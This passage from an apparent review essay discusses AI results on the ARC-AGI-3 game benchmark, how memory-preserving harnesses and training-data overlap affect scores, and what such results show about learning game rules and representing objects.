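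The most impressive scores are on *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a benchmark of new, turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal without instructions. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with such software, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

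The same model scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the system around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. When the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed long histories, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. A low score can therefore reflect missing memory rather than an inability to represent the game.

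### What success in a new game can show

A model may succeed in a new game by recombining familiar parts, or because it has read a walkthrough or seen footage of the game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* warns of such overlaps and gives the example of SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games. Its designers kept some games out of the data it learned to act from, but they had already tuned its image encoders on pictures from some of the held-out games. DARLA's room experiment had the same weakness.

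Prior exposure is less likely to explain results on ARC-AGI-3, because its designers deliberately made the games unfamiliar. But an agent can also learn each game's rules while playing. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that does this with an openly available language model and scored 75.56. The system tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It doesn't train any weights on the test games. Frieder credits many design choices together, so we can't tell from the score how much each one contributes.

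To test only whether an agent can recombine what it has learned, researchers would have to teach it two mechanics separately, such as keys that open doors and blocks that slide until they hit a wall, and then give it its first level where keys slide. If it solved that level in as few moves as an agent that had practised with sliding keys, it would have combined what it knew. A high total score over whole games could also come from quick learning by trial and error.

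ARC-AGI-3 is also a weak test of object discovery, because its 2D puzzles are simple and change only when the player acts. A model that does well on them could still lose track of a ball in an Atari game. But GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that a general model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game without a module designed to discover objects.

This is weaker evidence that an agent does not need to *represent* objects. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact symbolic models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules, and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. A model that writes its own symbols during play is compatible with the strong claim of Lake and colleagues, which allows for learned objects. It undercuts only the further claim that designers must build the objects in.
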